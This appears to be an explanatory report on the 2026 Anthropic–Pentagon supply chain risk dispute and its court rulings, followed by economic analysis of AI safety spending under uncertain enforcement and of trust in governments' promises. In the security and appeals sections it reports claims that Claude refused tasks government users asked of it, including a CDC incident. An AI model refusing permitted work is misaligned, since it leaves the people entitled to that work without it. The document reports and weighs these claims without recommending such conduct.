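On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. These threats are contradictory, because the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February.

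### What officials posted and what they signed

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, President Trump posted that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, though departments such as the Pentagon would have six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during the phase-out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also said that, effective immediately, no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

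The formal letters reached Anthropic on 4 March and were much narrower than the threat. Hegseth had used two statutes, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code and section 4713 of title 41, from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's note to contractors, *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), no American company had received such a designation before.

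| Document | Who had to stop | What they had to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's post, 27 February | Every federal agency | All use of Anthropic's technology |
| Hegseth's post, 27 February | Every company that does business with the military | All commercial activity with Anthropic, military or not |
| Section 3252 designation, 3 March | The Pentagon and its contractors | Using Anthropic as a supplier for national security systems |
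| Section 4713 designation, 3 March | The Pentagon and its contractors | Using Claude in the Pentagon's information systems |
| Memorandum from the Pentagon's chief information officer, 5 March | Pentagon offices and their contractors | Using Anthropic's products on any Pentagon system, within 180 days |

Congress wrote the older statute in 2010, when it feared that foreign suppliers would plant faulty or malicious components in military computers. It allows the secretary to exclude a supplier from national security systems. Judge Lin found nothing in it that lets him shut a company out of other agencies' work, or make every defence contractor stop dealing with it. The 2018 law covers more kinds of risk, but it also applies only to an agency's own contracts and the subcontracts under them. Lawfare explained that a government-wide ban would have required the secretary of homeland security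 and the director of national intelligence to issue exclusion orders too, after 30 days' notice to Anthropic. None of that appeared to have happened.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose interference counts as a risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What the secretary must do first | Consult officials, find in writing that milder measures are not reasonably available, and explain this to Congress | Make a similar written finding, and give the supplier notice and a chance to reply, unless the matter is urgent |
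| Where the supplier can sue | A federal district court | Only the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |
| Result for Anthropic | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Upheld 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

### Whether government lawyers defended the posts

In their reply brief, the government's lawyers conceded that the ban on commercial activity in Hegseth's post had no statutory basis, and they asked Judge Lin to assume that he could not have meant what he wrote because he lacked the power to order it. But when the court considered an injunction in March, they refused to agree to one that covered the ban, saying that the Pentagon "will take action as needed". Hegseth had still not rescinded the ban by late August.

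Judge Lin held that the post was a final decision a court could review, because the secretary himself had issued it in unqualified terms and the Pentagon could enforce it by quietly declining to sign future contracts with companies that disobeyed. The Government Accountability Office had treated Commerce's chip announcement in much the same way.

The government's lawyers also described the section 3252 designation to the court much more narrowly than Hegseth had in his posts. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, by the law firm Wiley, lists their statements. The lawyers said the designation did not cover a contractor's commercial work or its work for other agencies, and applied only where Anthropic was a formal subcontractor on a Pentagon project. They said a contractor could even use Claude under a general licence to write software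 for a national security system, unless the Pentagon separately told it not to.

The government's lawyers did defend the agencies that had obeyed Trump's post, but described their actions as "internal IT housekeeping" rather than obedience to a binding order. The agencies' own messages made this hard to believe. State Department staff were told "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP", and the Treasury Secretary announced that his department was dropping Anthropic at the president's direction. Judge Lin held that eight agencies besides the Pentagon had acted unlawfully by issuing such orders, but she rejected as unproven Anthropic's claim that the president had no power to give the instruction. The directive failed because it punished speech and gave the company no hearing, so a president who told agencies to change their software for ordinary reasons might well win in court.

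### The California ruling

Judge Lin had blocked both posts and the section 3252 designation with a preliminary injunction on 26 March. In her final ruling on 27 August, she found that officials had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public statements.

Much of her evidence came from the officials themselves. Their posts attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and ideology. The Pentagon's only written justification was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating the contract, who cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason the risk had grown. The memorandum was dated 2 March, three days after Hegseth announced the result. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close here" on a contract.

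Michael also warned in his memorandum that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic gave evidence that it cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. The government produced nothing to contradict this, stopped relying on Michael's claim, and argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version.

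The designation also failed under the statute. Section 3252 concerns covert sabotage by an adversary, and Judge Lin held that openly refusing a contract term does not qualify. Hegseth had told Congress that milder measures would not work but had not discussed any, and the risk assessment had come from the wrong under secretary. Lin set the designation aside but left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

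### The appeals ruling

Four weeks later the D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 designation in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. The restrictions Anthropic trains into the model had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and a recent dispute over a military operation abroad had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

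The courts disagree partly because the statutes are worded differently. One refers to an "adversary," and it is hard to call an American company that for insisting on its terms. Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to disrupt its use, and a model that refuses some tasks fits that wording more easily.

The two rulings conflict on the Constitution. The D.C. Circuit majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, whereas Judge Lin found that it had done so because Anthropic spoke out. The majority also thought it enough that the Pentagon notified Anthropic promptly and heard its objections afterwards. The same court had ruled in August on a case brought by Hesai, which the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company". It held then that officials must give notice first unless they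 can show a particular need for urgency. The 2018 law lets an agency delay notice for urgent national security reasons, so the cases may be distinguishable, but the Pentagon had been negotiating with Anthropic for months.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), its petition argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, makes a similar complaint on behalf of contractors generally in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). The concern is reasonable, because most leading developers train their models to refuse some requests.

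Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them, but the California ruling blocks everything else.

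### How strong the security argument is

The Pentagon's worry is more reasonable than Hegseth's post makes it seem. Nobody can predict a large language model's behaviour by examining its internal workings, and Anthropic trains Claude to follow principles that the company chooses. Michael told the court that in a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would need to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two limits. A commander with minutes to act would find that unacceptable. Cancelling the Pentagon's own contract would also leave Claude in products that other contractors build for the Pentagon.

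Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues the Pentagon's side for the America First Policy Institute. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but says the California ruling gives too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses".

Judge Lin answered the technical point by saying that Anthropic's models are no more opaque than anyone else's, as the government conceded, and that the Pentagon tests each one. Testing works well against crude tampering but less well against rare refusals, because testers can't reproduce every wartime situation. The incidents themselves were weak evidence, though. In the refusal that the government cited repeatedly in California, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using Claude's ordinary commercial version, and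 Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. In the overseas operation, an Anthropic executive had questioned a use of Claude, but Amodei confirmed before the designation that the company had no objection.

The government's later conduct also makes it unlikely that officials truly feared sabotage. In April, the White House discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a powerful new model, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency was starting to use it.

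The security argument justifies the Pentagon buying from another supplier, which Anthropic never disputed, and gives some support to keeping Claude out of weapons that contractors build. It does not justify stopping a defence contractor from using Claude in its work for a hospital.

### What contractors and customers did

Judge Lin issued an injunction 27 days after the posts. Well before then, defence contractors had begun reviewing their use of Claude, and many had looked for ways to end it. Law firms had sent alerts suggesting that contractors might do best to reconsider their relationship with Anthropic. One partner, which had been paying Anthropic millions of dollars a year, had moved its work for the Food and Drug Administration to a competing model, although neither formal designation covered that agency.

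More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with what it called "deep fear, confusion, and doubt", and investors asked similar questions. Trade associations told the court that their members had seen contracts terminated and partnerships frozen, and did not know what to do about products that already contained work done with Claude. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence-related customers by 50–100% and cost it several billion dollars in 2026.

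Hegseth's wording was especially awkward for cloud companies. The Pentagon used Claude through partners' platforms, and outside cloud providers helped test each model. Those providers do business with the military, so obeying the post literally would have forced them to choose between Pentagon contracts and selling Claude to anyone.

Anthropic kept its two limits despite the threat. The government cited reports that the company's revenue grew in the spring, but Judge Lin gave the growth little weight because her injunction was in force by then.

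### Why an unlawful threat can still work

A contractor reading Hegseth's post had to estimate how likely the Pentagon was to punish it for keeping Claude, which is a different question from whether a court would uphold the ban. The Pentagon can choose among suppliers without giving its reasons, so a company that loses a contract it hoped for can rarely prove why.

Suppose a contractor makes $10 million a year from military work and would have to spend $300,000 to replace Claude with another model. If p is the chance that keeping Claude costs it a year of that work, replacing it is cheaper when

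p × $10 million > $300,000,

which is any chance above 3%. A contractor who is 95% sure that the Pentagon will do nothing should still switch. The figures are hypothetical, but most companies that depend on the military would face similarly lopsided stakes.

Switching away from Anthropic costs a contractor little, but Anthropic loses a great deal when many contractors do it. If a hundred contractors that each paid Anthropic $1 million a year switched, it would lose $100 million a year, and none of them would have a good enough reason to sue. Pressure through customers is therefore effective even when the target has the money and the will to fight, as Anthropic did.

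Delay also helps whoever makes the threat. The final ruling in California came six months after the posts, on the day Trump's phase-out period would have ended. Without an early injunction, Anthropic would have won its case just as the last agencies finished removing Claude. The D.C. Circuit took 200 days to decide the other case, even though it had agreed to expedite it. A small supplier might not survive that long, or be able to pay for lawsuits in two courts at once.

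Hegseth's announcement was what economists call cheap talk, because he gave up nothing by posting it, but contractors had evidence that he meant it. He had warned Anthropic on 24 February and acted three days later. His lawyers later stopped defending the ban but refused to withdraw it, so the risk remained.

The threat worked less well on Anthropic itself, partly because it is unclear whether giving in would have spared it the punishment. The government told Judge Lin that it feared hidden changes to Claude regardless of what the contract said. She took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have avoided the measures by signing on 27 February.

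### What a threatened company can do

A company in Anthropic's position needs the formal document quickly, because the deadlines run from it and the post may describe it wrongly. Anthropic had the letters on 4 March, so it had until 3 May to challenge the section 4713 designation. Anthropic (2026) told the D.C. Circuit that it received the written determination behind the section 4713 letter only on 19 March, ten days after it had filed suit. The company should ask the agency in writing which statute it is using, what findings it made and what evidence it relied on, and should file by the deadline even if the agency does not answer.

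The next step is to compare the document's scope with the statute's and check that there is only one document. Before it knew the legal basis, Anthropic assumed that Hegseth would use section 3252. Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026) quotes a public statement in which Anthropic told customers that a designation under that section could not affect how contractors used Claude to serve other customers. This was correct and useful, but it was the second statute that survived in court.

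Customers need that explanation early because they start leaving within days, but they may not trust even an accurate one from the company under attack. The government's own words carry more weight. Once its lawyers had told the court that the designation did not cover commercial work, a copy of that statement was probably the most persuasive thing Anthropic could send to a nervous customer. A contractor that is still unsure can ask its contracting officer, the official who manages its contract, for a written instruction. If the officer won't put a ban in writing, the contractor has reason to doubt that one applies.

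A threatened company should also sue quickly and ask for interim relief. Anthropic filed in both courts on 9 March, ten days after the posts, and had an injunction in California by 26 March. xAI was later denied an injunction in Minnesota because it had delayed. Anthropic also used statements from its executives about customers' reactions and lost contracts to show the court what the posts had already done. Companies should therefore record every worried call and cancelled meeting from the first day.

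Acting quickly does not guarantee success. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while it heard the case. The judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court interference in military purchasing during a war. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), they accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm but saw its interests as "primarily financial in nature". Evidence of lost money had more effect in California, where Anthropic had also persuaded the judge that officials were punishing its speech.

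Companies should expect a court to read everything they write during the dispute. Judge Lin relied on Anthropic's polite emails and offers to help with a handover, which made it hard to portray the company as hostile. The government relied on a leaked internal memo in which Amodei accused the Pentagon and OpenAI, a rival developer, of lying.

Even a company that does all this may lose the government as a customer, because courts very rarely order an agency to buy something. Judge Lin did not, and after the September ruling the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its contractors' military work too. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* includes advice from lawyers at Blank Rome that contractors should consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, though the ruling does not require that. A contractor that wants to keep Claude for its other customers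 can separate that work from its Pentagon work and record which tools it used for the Pentagon.

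## Deciding how much to spend on safety when enforcement is uncertain

Few companies will ever face a threat like the Pentagon's against Anthropic. More commonly, developers must decide how much to spend this year on testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting them from theft and writing the documents a regulator might want, without knowing whether anyone will enforce the rules that require this work.

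The usual advice to spend if the expected benefit exceeds the cost fails when a company cannot get its money back and can delay the decision, because spending now gives up the chance to see first what the government does. Economists call the value of that chance the option value of waiting. *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), by Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, is the standard textbook on it.

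### The value of waiting

Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, imagines a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today, but next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, building now is worth $300 after costs. Waiting a year and building only if the price has risen is worth $386, because the company avoids the loss it would take if the price fell. Some simulations in McDonald and Siegel's *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982) showed that, with plausible figures, it could be best to wait until a project's benefits were twice its cost.

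The same arithmetic works for safety spending. Suppose a programme costs 100. It is worth 180 to the company if the government enforces the rule, and 40 if it doesn't, from fewer accidents and easier sales. The company can wait a year and find out, but if enforcement comes, the delay will have lost it 20 of the value. With q as the chance of enforcement:

- investing now is worth 180q + 40(1 − q) − 100 = 140q − 60
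- waiting is worth q × (180 − 20 − 100) = 60q

| Chance of enforcement | Investing now | Waiting a year | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −18 | 18 | Wait |
| 43% | 0 | 26 | Wait |
| 60% | 24 | 36 | Wait |
| 75% | 45 | 45 | Either |
| 90% | 66 | 54 | Invest now |

The programme covers its cost on average once q, the probability of enforcement, is above 0.43, but investing immediately is better than waiting only when q is above 0.75. A manager who puts the chance of enforcement at 60% and considers only whether the programme covers its cost will invest a year too early and lose 12 compared with waiting.

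The break-even point has a simple general form. If C is the cost, L the programme's worth without enforcement and D the loss from a year's delay, investing at once is better when

q / (1 − q) > (C − L) / D.

In the example, C − L is 60 and D is 20, so starting now is worthwhile only if the odds of enforcement are better than three to one, a probability above 75%. The formula does not include the programme's value under enforcement, 180. As long as the programme would still be worth starting a year late, that value affects whether the company ever does the work, but not when. Threatening heavier fines in later years therefore does little to hurry companies. Fines for the year of delay do hurry them, because they raise D.

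The model suits rules that are not yet in force and spending beyond what the law requires, but not duties that already apply, such as those under California's SB 53.

### When waiting is worth less

The 75% threshold depends on the assumptions that the company cannot recover its spending, that a year's delay does little harm, and that the programme is worth much less without the rule. Relaxing any of them would justify starting the work earlier.

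| Change to the example | C − L | D | Invest at once if the chance of enforcement is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 20 | 75% |
| The company can get back 90 of the 100 if the rule lapses | 10 | 20 | 33% |
| The programme takes so long to build that waiting loses 60 | 60 | 60 | 50% |
| The programme is worth 80 without the rule | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| The programme is worth 100 or more without the rule | 0 or less | 20 | Any chance |
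| A year's wait has only a 50% chance of settling the question | 60 | 20 | 60% |

Some safety work is much easier for a company to reverse than other work. A contract with outside testers may end after a month's notice, and engineers can move to other projects, but a secure facility for storing model weights has little other use.

Long projects are different because a company that waits has nothing ready when enforcement starts, while one that begins early can limit its loss by stopping halfway. Maoz (2008), in *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, shows mathematically that more uncertainty reduces investment when building takes little time, but that when it takes long enough, moderate uncertainty raises investment and only a larger amount lowers it. Security against a well-funded thief probably takes that long to build, but a published safety framework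 does not.

Competition can also remove the value of waiting. Mason and Weeds (2003), in *Can Greater Uncertainty Hasten Investment*, showed that greater uncertainty can lead companies to invest sooner when the first to invest gains an advantage and companies affect one another's returns. A developer might gain such an advantage if regulators copied its testing methods into the eventual rule, which is a real possibility for a handful of leading companies but unlikely for the rest.

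In the table's last row, the company waits a year and half the time learns nothing, so it must make its final decision a year late and no better informed. Waiting without learning anything is common in AI policy. Exporters who waited a year for Commerce to settle the status of the AI Diffusion Rule would have had to wait another six months. Commerce may also be giving companies less information. *Mind the Gap* (Powers 2026), an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes a department that is stressing enforcement of export controls while engaging less with industry. Both changes favour early spending, because enforcement is more likely and companies learn less by waiting.

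The model also leaves out harm to other people. Society has a reason to wait for more information, because money spent on compliance is hard to recover, but also a reason to act sooner, because the theft of an AI model and some accidents cannot be undone. A company counts compliance spending in full because the money is its own, but it counts the irreversible harms only as far as courts, customers or its own conscience make it.

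### What it costs a government to remove the uncertainty

A government that wants early investment can promise that its policy will vary less. Choi, Schlom and Zhu (2026) calculate the cost of such a promise in *Providing Certainty*. In their example, a firm pays 6 to invest and earns 1 in each of two periods, so it needs a subsidy. The government's cost per unit of subsidy is equally likely to be 1 or 2, and everyone will know which by the second period.

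The cheapest offer that covers the firm's costs is a subsidy of 8 if subsidies turn out to be cheap for the government and nothing if they turn out to be expensive. With that offer, the firm would wait to see which happens, because it would expect to gain 1.5 by waiting. To get the firm to invest now, the government has to offer 5 in the cheap case and 3 in the expensive one. The average subsidy is still 4, but the government's expected cost rises from 4 to 5.5, and in this example the firm is no better off.

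A regulator's equivalent would be a promise to enforce a rule even in years when it would rather not. Such a promise would limit the regulator's flexibility, which helps to explain why governments often avoid committing themselves, even as they complain that companies are slow to act. Pindyck argued in 1990 that stability and credibility may matter more than tax incentives for a government that wants more investment.

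### What happened in other industries

The closest evidence comes from electricity. Many American states require power companies to get a minimum share of their supply from renewable sources. Fabrizio (2013), in *The Effect of Regulatory Uncertainty on Investment*, asked whether companies built less in response to these requirements in states with a record of reversing policy. Between 1996 and 2001, twenty-four states passed laws to restructure their electricity markets, and eight later repealed them. The repeals did not directly concern renewable energy, so they served as a sign of how likely any energy policy in that state was to be reversed.

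Fabrizio's slides on an earlier version, *Investments Under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2011), give the raw averages. After the renewable requirement took effect, yearly additions of renewable capacity rose by 176 megawatts, from 28 to 204, in states that had not repealed a restructuring law, and by 63, from 45 to 108, in states that had. The difference between the two increases remained after Fabrizio controlled for electricity prices, demand, existing capacity and fixed differences between states. The repeals mattered for investment aimed at a state's own unmet requirement but not for investment aimed at demand elsewhere in the region, which supports the explanation.

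The sample is small, with 49 states and only eight repeals. Wind farm investors also make money from the rule, whereas an AI developer mostly bears the cost of a safety rule. The finding therefore applies best to businesses that would sell to regulated developers, such as auditors and testing firms, which will hire slowly if they think the requirement to buy their services may be repealed.

Renewable energy policy in Ontario and Texas is relevant to weighing government announcements against legal text. Ontario's government set its renewable targets and prices largely through ministerial directives, which successive ministers kept changing. Texas wrote its renewable energy standard into legislation, and more than 25 bills to alter or repeal it failed. Renewable energy firms named policy instability as a major reason investment in Ontario fell short.

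Handley and Limão (2017), in *Policy Uncertainty, Trade, and Welfare*, measured the effect of a threat that the government never carried out. China had received normal American tariff rates since 1980, but only temporarily. In the 1990s Congress voted every year on whether to withdraw them, and the House passed a withdrawal three times. Withdrawal would have raised the average tariff on Chinese goods in 2000 from 4% to 31%. When China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001, the tariffs on its goods hardly changed, but the low rate became permanent.

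Handley and Limão found that from 2000 to 2005, Chinese exports to the United States grew faster in industries that had faced larger threatened tariff increases. The effect appeared only in industries where companies must spend money they can't recover before they can export, as the theory of waiting predicts. Removing the threat accounted for about a third of the export growth in those years. American consumers gained as much as they would have from a permanent tariff cut of 13 percentage points.

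This is stronger evidence than the electricity study because it covers thousands of products, and the researchers could check for other explanations, such as a general boom in Chinese exports or American imports. It also shows that a good record did little to reassure exporters, who held back until the law changed even though China had kept its status for two decades.

The broadest study, *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty* (Baker, Bloom and Davis, 2016), is the weakest on cause and effect. The researchers built an index by counting articles in ten American newspapers that mentioned the economy, uncertainty and a policy term such as "regulation" or "Congress". Students who read 12,000 articles produced a very similar index. When the newspaper index rose, companies that depended on government purchases cut investment and hiring more than others did. A rise as large as the one between 2005–06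 and 2011–12 tended to be followed by a fall of about 6% in total investment. Baker and colleagues warn that this link may not be causal, since governments change policy in response to bad economic news, which also depresses investment.

Together, the three studies make it very likely that unstable policy leads companies to delay spending that they can't recover and that pays off only under the policy. None of the studies covers safety spending, and some safety work doesn't fit that description.

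### What researchers know about AI companies

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how AI companies' safety spending responds to uncertainty about policy. Companies seldom publish what they spend on safety, and if they did, they would define it differently from one another.

The closest work, *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market* (2026), links news about AI policy to share returns rather than to spending on safety. It suggests that companies that invest heavily may be the most sensitive to this news. Share prices reflect what investors expect a company to earn, which could rise or fall when it spends more on safety.

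Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies of people who build AI systems. They found that awareness had grown and companies had made responsible AI work more routine, but staff still lacked training and support. Rules in force or expected, such as the EU's AI Act, help responsible AI teams get funding, and Deng and colleagues urge policymakers to use the signal that anticipated regulation sends. This suggests that even an uncertain rule can raise spending, because staff can cite it when asking for a budget. But 106 of the studies relied on interviews, which cannot show how much a company would have spent without the rule, and only two ran controlled experiments.

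Theorists who model AI safety regulation usually assume that everyone knows the rule. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), one provider supplies a model and competing firms build products on it. The firms treat the provider's safety work as a substitute for their own, so they do less when the provider does more. A minimum standard set below what the firms would do anyway changes nothing. A moderate minimum for the provider helps the industry whenever the firms are also investing.

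*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a similar chain, in which specialists adapt a general developer's technology, but reaches a less reassuring result. A weak standard that applies only to the specialists can make the final product less safe. A half-enforced rule may work much like a weak one, so a developer that expects its customers to carry the legal duty has a reason to spend less on safety. Applying the result to half-enforced rules is an inference, since the model does not include uncertainty about enforcement.

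### Promises without legal force

Companies make announcements too. In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, including testing models before release, protecting model weights and reporting on capabilities and limits. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments carried no penalties of their own.

Researchers have scored how well all 16 companies kept the eight commitments. They divided the commitments into 30 indicators and gave each company a point for every indicator its public documents showed it had met, using its flagship model at the end of 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

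| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information on risks | 53% |
| Testing by attempted attack (red-teaming) | 35% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report weaknesses | 34% |
| Securing model weights | 17% |

Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on securing model weights. The researchers' full list of scores gives an average of 23%. Palantir, which has full marks in the list, accounts for the whole difference between this and the other average. The top score is less impressive than it looks, because a company that makes no audio or images received the maximum score for marking them. Among the eight companies that do make them, the average was 84%.

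The exercise measures what companies disclosed, which is not always what they did. A company might guard its weights well and say nothing, since security is the subject companies have most reason to keep quiet about. But some companies described their controls publicly without helping thieves much, so secrecy probably doesn't explain all eleven zeros.

The scores also can't be used to measure what the commitments changed, because the researchers had no earlier scores for the same companies and no comparable companies that had signed nothing. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight 45%. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading developers, averaged 74% and the other signatories 41%. The early signatories may have taken their promises more seriously, or large developers may just have had more safety staff and more to publish.

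Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, argues that a stated commitment to behave ethically signals ethical intent only if companies that make such statements reliably behave differently from those that don't. By that test, the White House commitments carried some information about a few companies and very little about most. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which they would do anyway to win customers. Only OpenAI and Anthropic received credit for sharing information with the government, which they did through agreements with the US AI Safety Institute.

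The voluntary promises that companies visibly kept were mostly cheap or good for sales. If a government wants safety work that is expensive and that customers cannot see, it should ask for evidence at the start or pass a law.

### Whether uncertainty delays safety work

The argument that uncertain enforcement discourages safety spending follows from the model and has the best evidence, though all of that evidence comes from other industries. The argument is strongest for work that a company needs only because of a particular rule. Employers whose early work to comply with Colorado's first AI act was wasted will remember that the next time a state sets a deadline.

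Many compliance lawyers would argue that cautious companies respond to uncertainty by building to the strictest rule they think plausible. This can be rational. Suppose it costs 60 to meet a lenient rule and 100 to meet a strict one, and upgrading later costs 120 because the company has to withdraw the product and repeat its tests. Building to the strict rule costs 40 more now and saves 120 if that rule takes effect, so it is worthwhile if the chance of that is above one in three. If upgrading later costs only 45, the chance has to be above about 89%.

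Companies that sell one product everywhere are the most likely to follow the strictest rule in all their markets, because keeping separate versions is expensive. Punishment can have the same effect when compliance is cheap, as when the defence contractors dropped Claude over a ban that no statute supported. But the strictest rule doesn't always improve safety the most. A company that meets the rule requiring the most documents may have less money left for testing.

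Others think regulators matter less than lawsuits, insurers and customers. In the model, all three raise L, the programme's value without enforcement, and a programme with L above 100 should start today whatever the US or EU does. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) finds considerable potential for insurers to act as regulators of the most advanced AI. An insurer that covers several developers would also gain from safety research that no single developer wants to pay for because rival developers would benefit too.

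This argument has fairly clear limits. A company cannot pay out more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit deters less as the possible disaster grows. Customers reward the safety measures they can see, but they can't see the security of model weights, which had the lowest White House scores. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* also finds a collective-action problem, in which competing companies invest less in safety than would be best for the industry as a whole.

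Customers and courts probably give companies enough reason to start ordinary safety work, such as stopping a chatbot from giving dangerous advice, without a regulator. They probably don't give companies enough reason to protect against rare and very large harms, so the delay caused by uncertainty about enforcement is a real problem there. If a government can make only one credible promise about AI safety, it should be about those harms.

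### Dividing the budget

A company rarely has to choose between a whole programme and none. Because the break-even formula works for each part separately, splitting the budget usually beats a single decision. The programme that cost 100 might consist of three parts:

| Part | Cost | Worth without enforcement | Loss from a year's delay | Start now if the chance of enforcement is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
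| Work that customers and insurers want anyway: an inventory of systems, basic testing, an incident log | 30 | 35 | 5 | Any chance |
| Slow work with little other use: secure storage for model weights | 40 | 5 | 12 | 74% |
| Documents written for one particular rule | 30 | 0 | 3 | 91% |

The totals are still 100, 40 and 20, and treating the programme as one block gives the same 75% threshold. But if the programme is split into three parts, nearly a third of the spending should start at once. Suppose the parts are worth 60, 70 and 50 under enforcement, or 180 in total, as before. At a 60% chance of enforcement, starting the first part now and waiting on the other two is worth 41, compared with 36 for waiting on everything and 24 for starting everything.

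The figures are hypothetical, and the middle row deserves the most scrutiny. Its threshold falls quickly if the work takes longer than expected or if a theft would cost the company more than assumed. If secure storage were worth 25 without enforcement instead of 5, the company should start once the chance of enforcement was above 56%. Managers who are unsure about a slow project would do better to spend a week estimating what a theft would cost them than guessing what the regulator will do.

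## Weighing another government's promises on AI

Unlike a developer that misjudges a regulator, a government that relies on another government's promise can rarely argue its case in court, so it has to judge beforehand how hard the promise would be to break. Officials in Beijing, London or Brussels assessing an American statement on AI can check whether the president has the power to do what he has promised, whether the promise is in American law, and what consequences he would face for breaking it.

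Iran's experience shows why the legal checks matter. President Obama made the 2015 agreement limiting Iran's nuclear programme as a political commitment, without asking the Senate to approve a treaty. That March, during the negotiations, 47 Republican senators told Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke such a deal "with the stroke of a pen". The senators wanted to stop the agreement, but they were right about American law. President Trump withdrew from the agreement in May 2018.

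A U.S. treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting. It is harder to leave than a political commitment, though presidents have withdrawn from treaties without asking the Senate, and Congress can override a treaty in domestic law with a later statute. Few American promises to China on technology become treaties. Most concern export controls, which the Commerce Department can change by publishing a rule in the Federal Register, so Beijing can learn more there than from a joint statement.

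### What breaking a promise costs a leader

Political scientists use the term "audience costs" for the punishment a leader suffers at home for backing down in public. The idea comes from James Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994), which models two states in a dispute over a prize. At every moment, each can attack, give way or let the crisis continue. The punishment for giving way grows the longer the crisis lasts, because the public has watched its leader commit. The state whose public would punish a retreat more heavily is less likely to retreat, whatever the military balance, and its opponent knows this. Fearon suggested that democracies can therefore signal their intentions more clearly than other states.

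Michael Tomz tested the mechanism in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007), using survey experiments on American adults. All the respondents read about a country that had invaded its neighbour. Some read that the president had stayed out, and others that he had threatened to use force and then done nothing. The invader succeeded either way, but disapproval of the president was about 16 percentage points higher after the empty threat. It rose further when he had escalated more before backing down. Respondents explained that they cared about their country's reputation.

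In *The Cost of Empty Threats: A Penny, Not a Pound* (2011), Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard looked for the same effect in real crises since 1945 and found hardly any. Leaders seldom make threats clear enough to commit themselves to acting. Voters care more about whether a policy is good than whether it matches an earlier speech, and the authoritarian governments being threatened do not seem to think about American voters in the way the theory requires. The two findings are compatible. People dislike inconsistency when a survey describes it to them, but in a real crisis they have other things to think about, and politicians' vague statements make inconsistency harder to notice.

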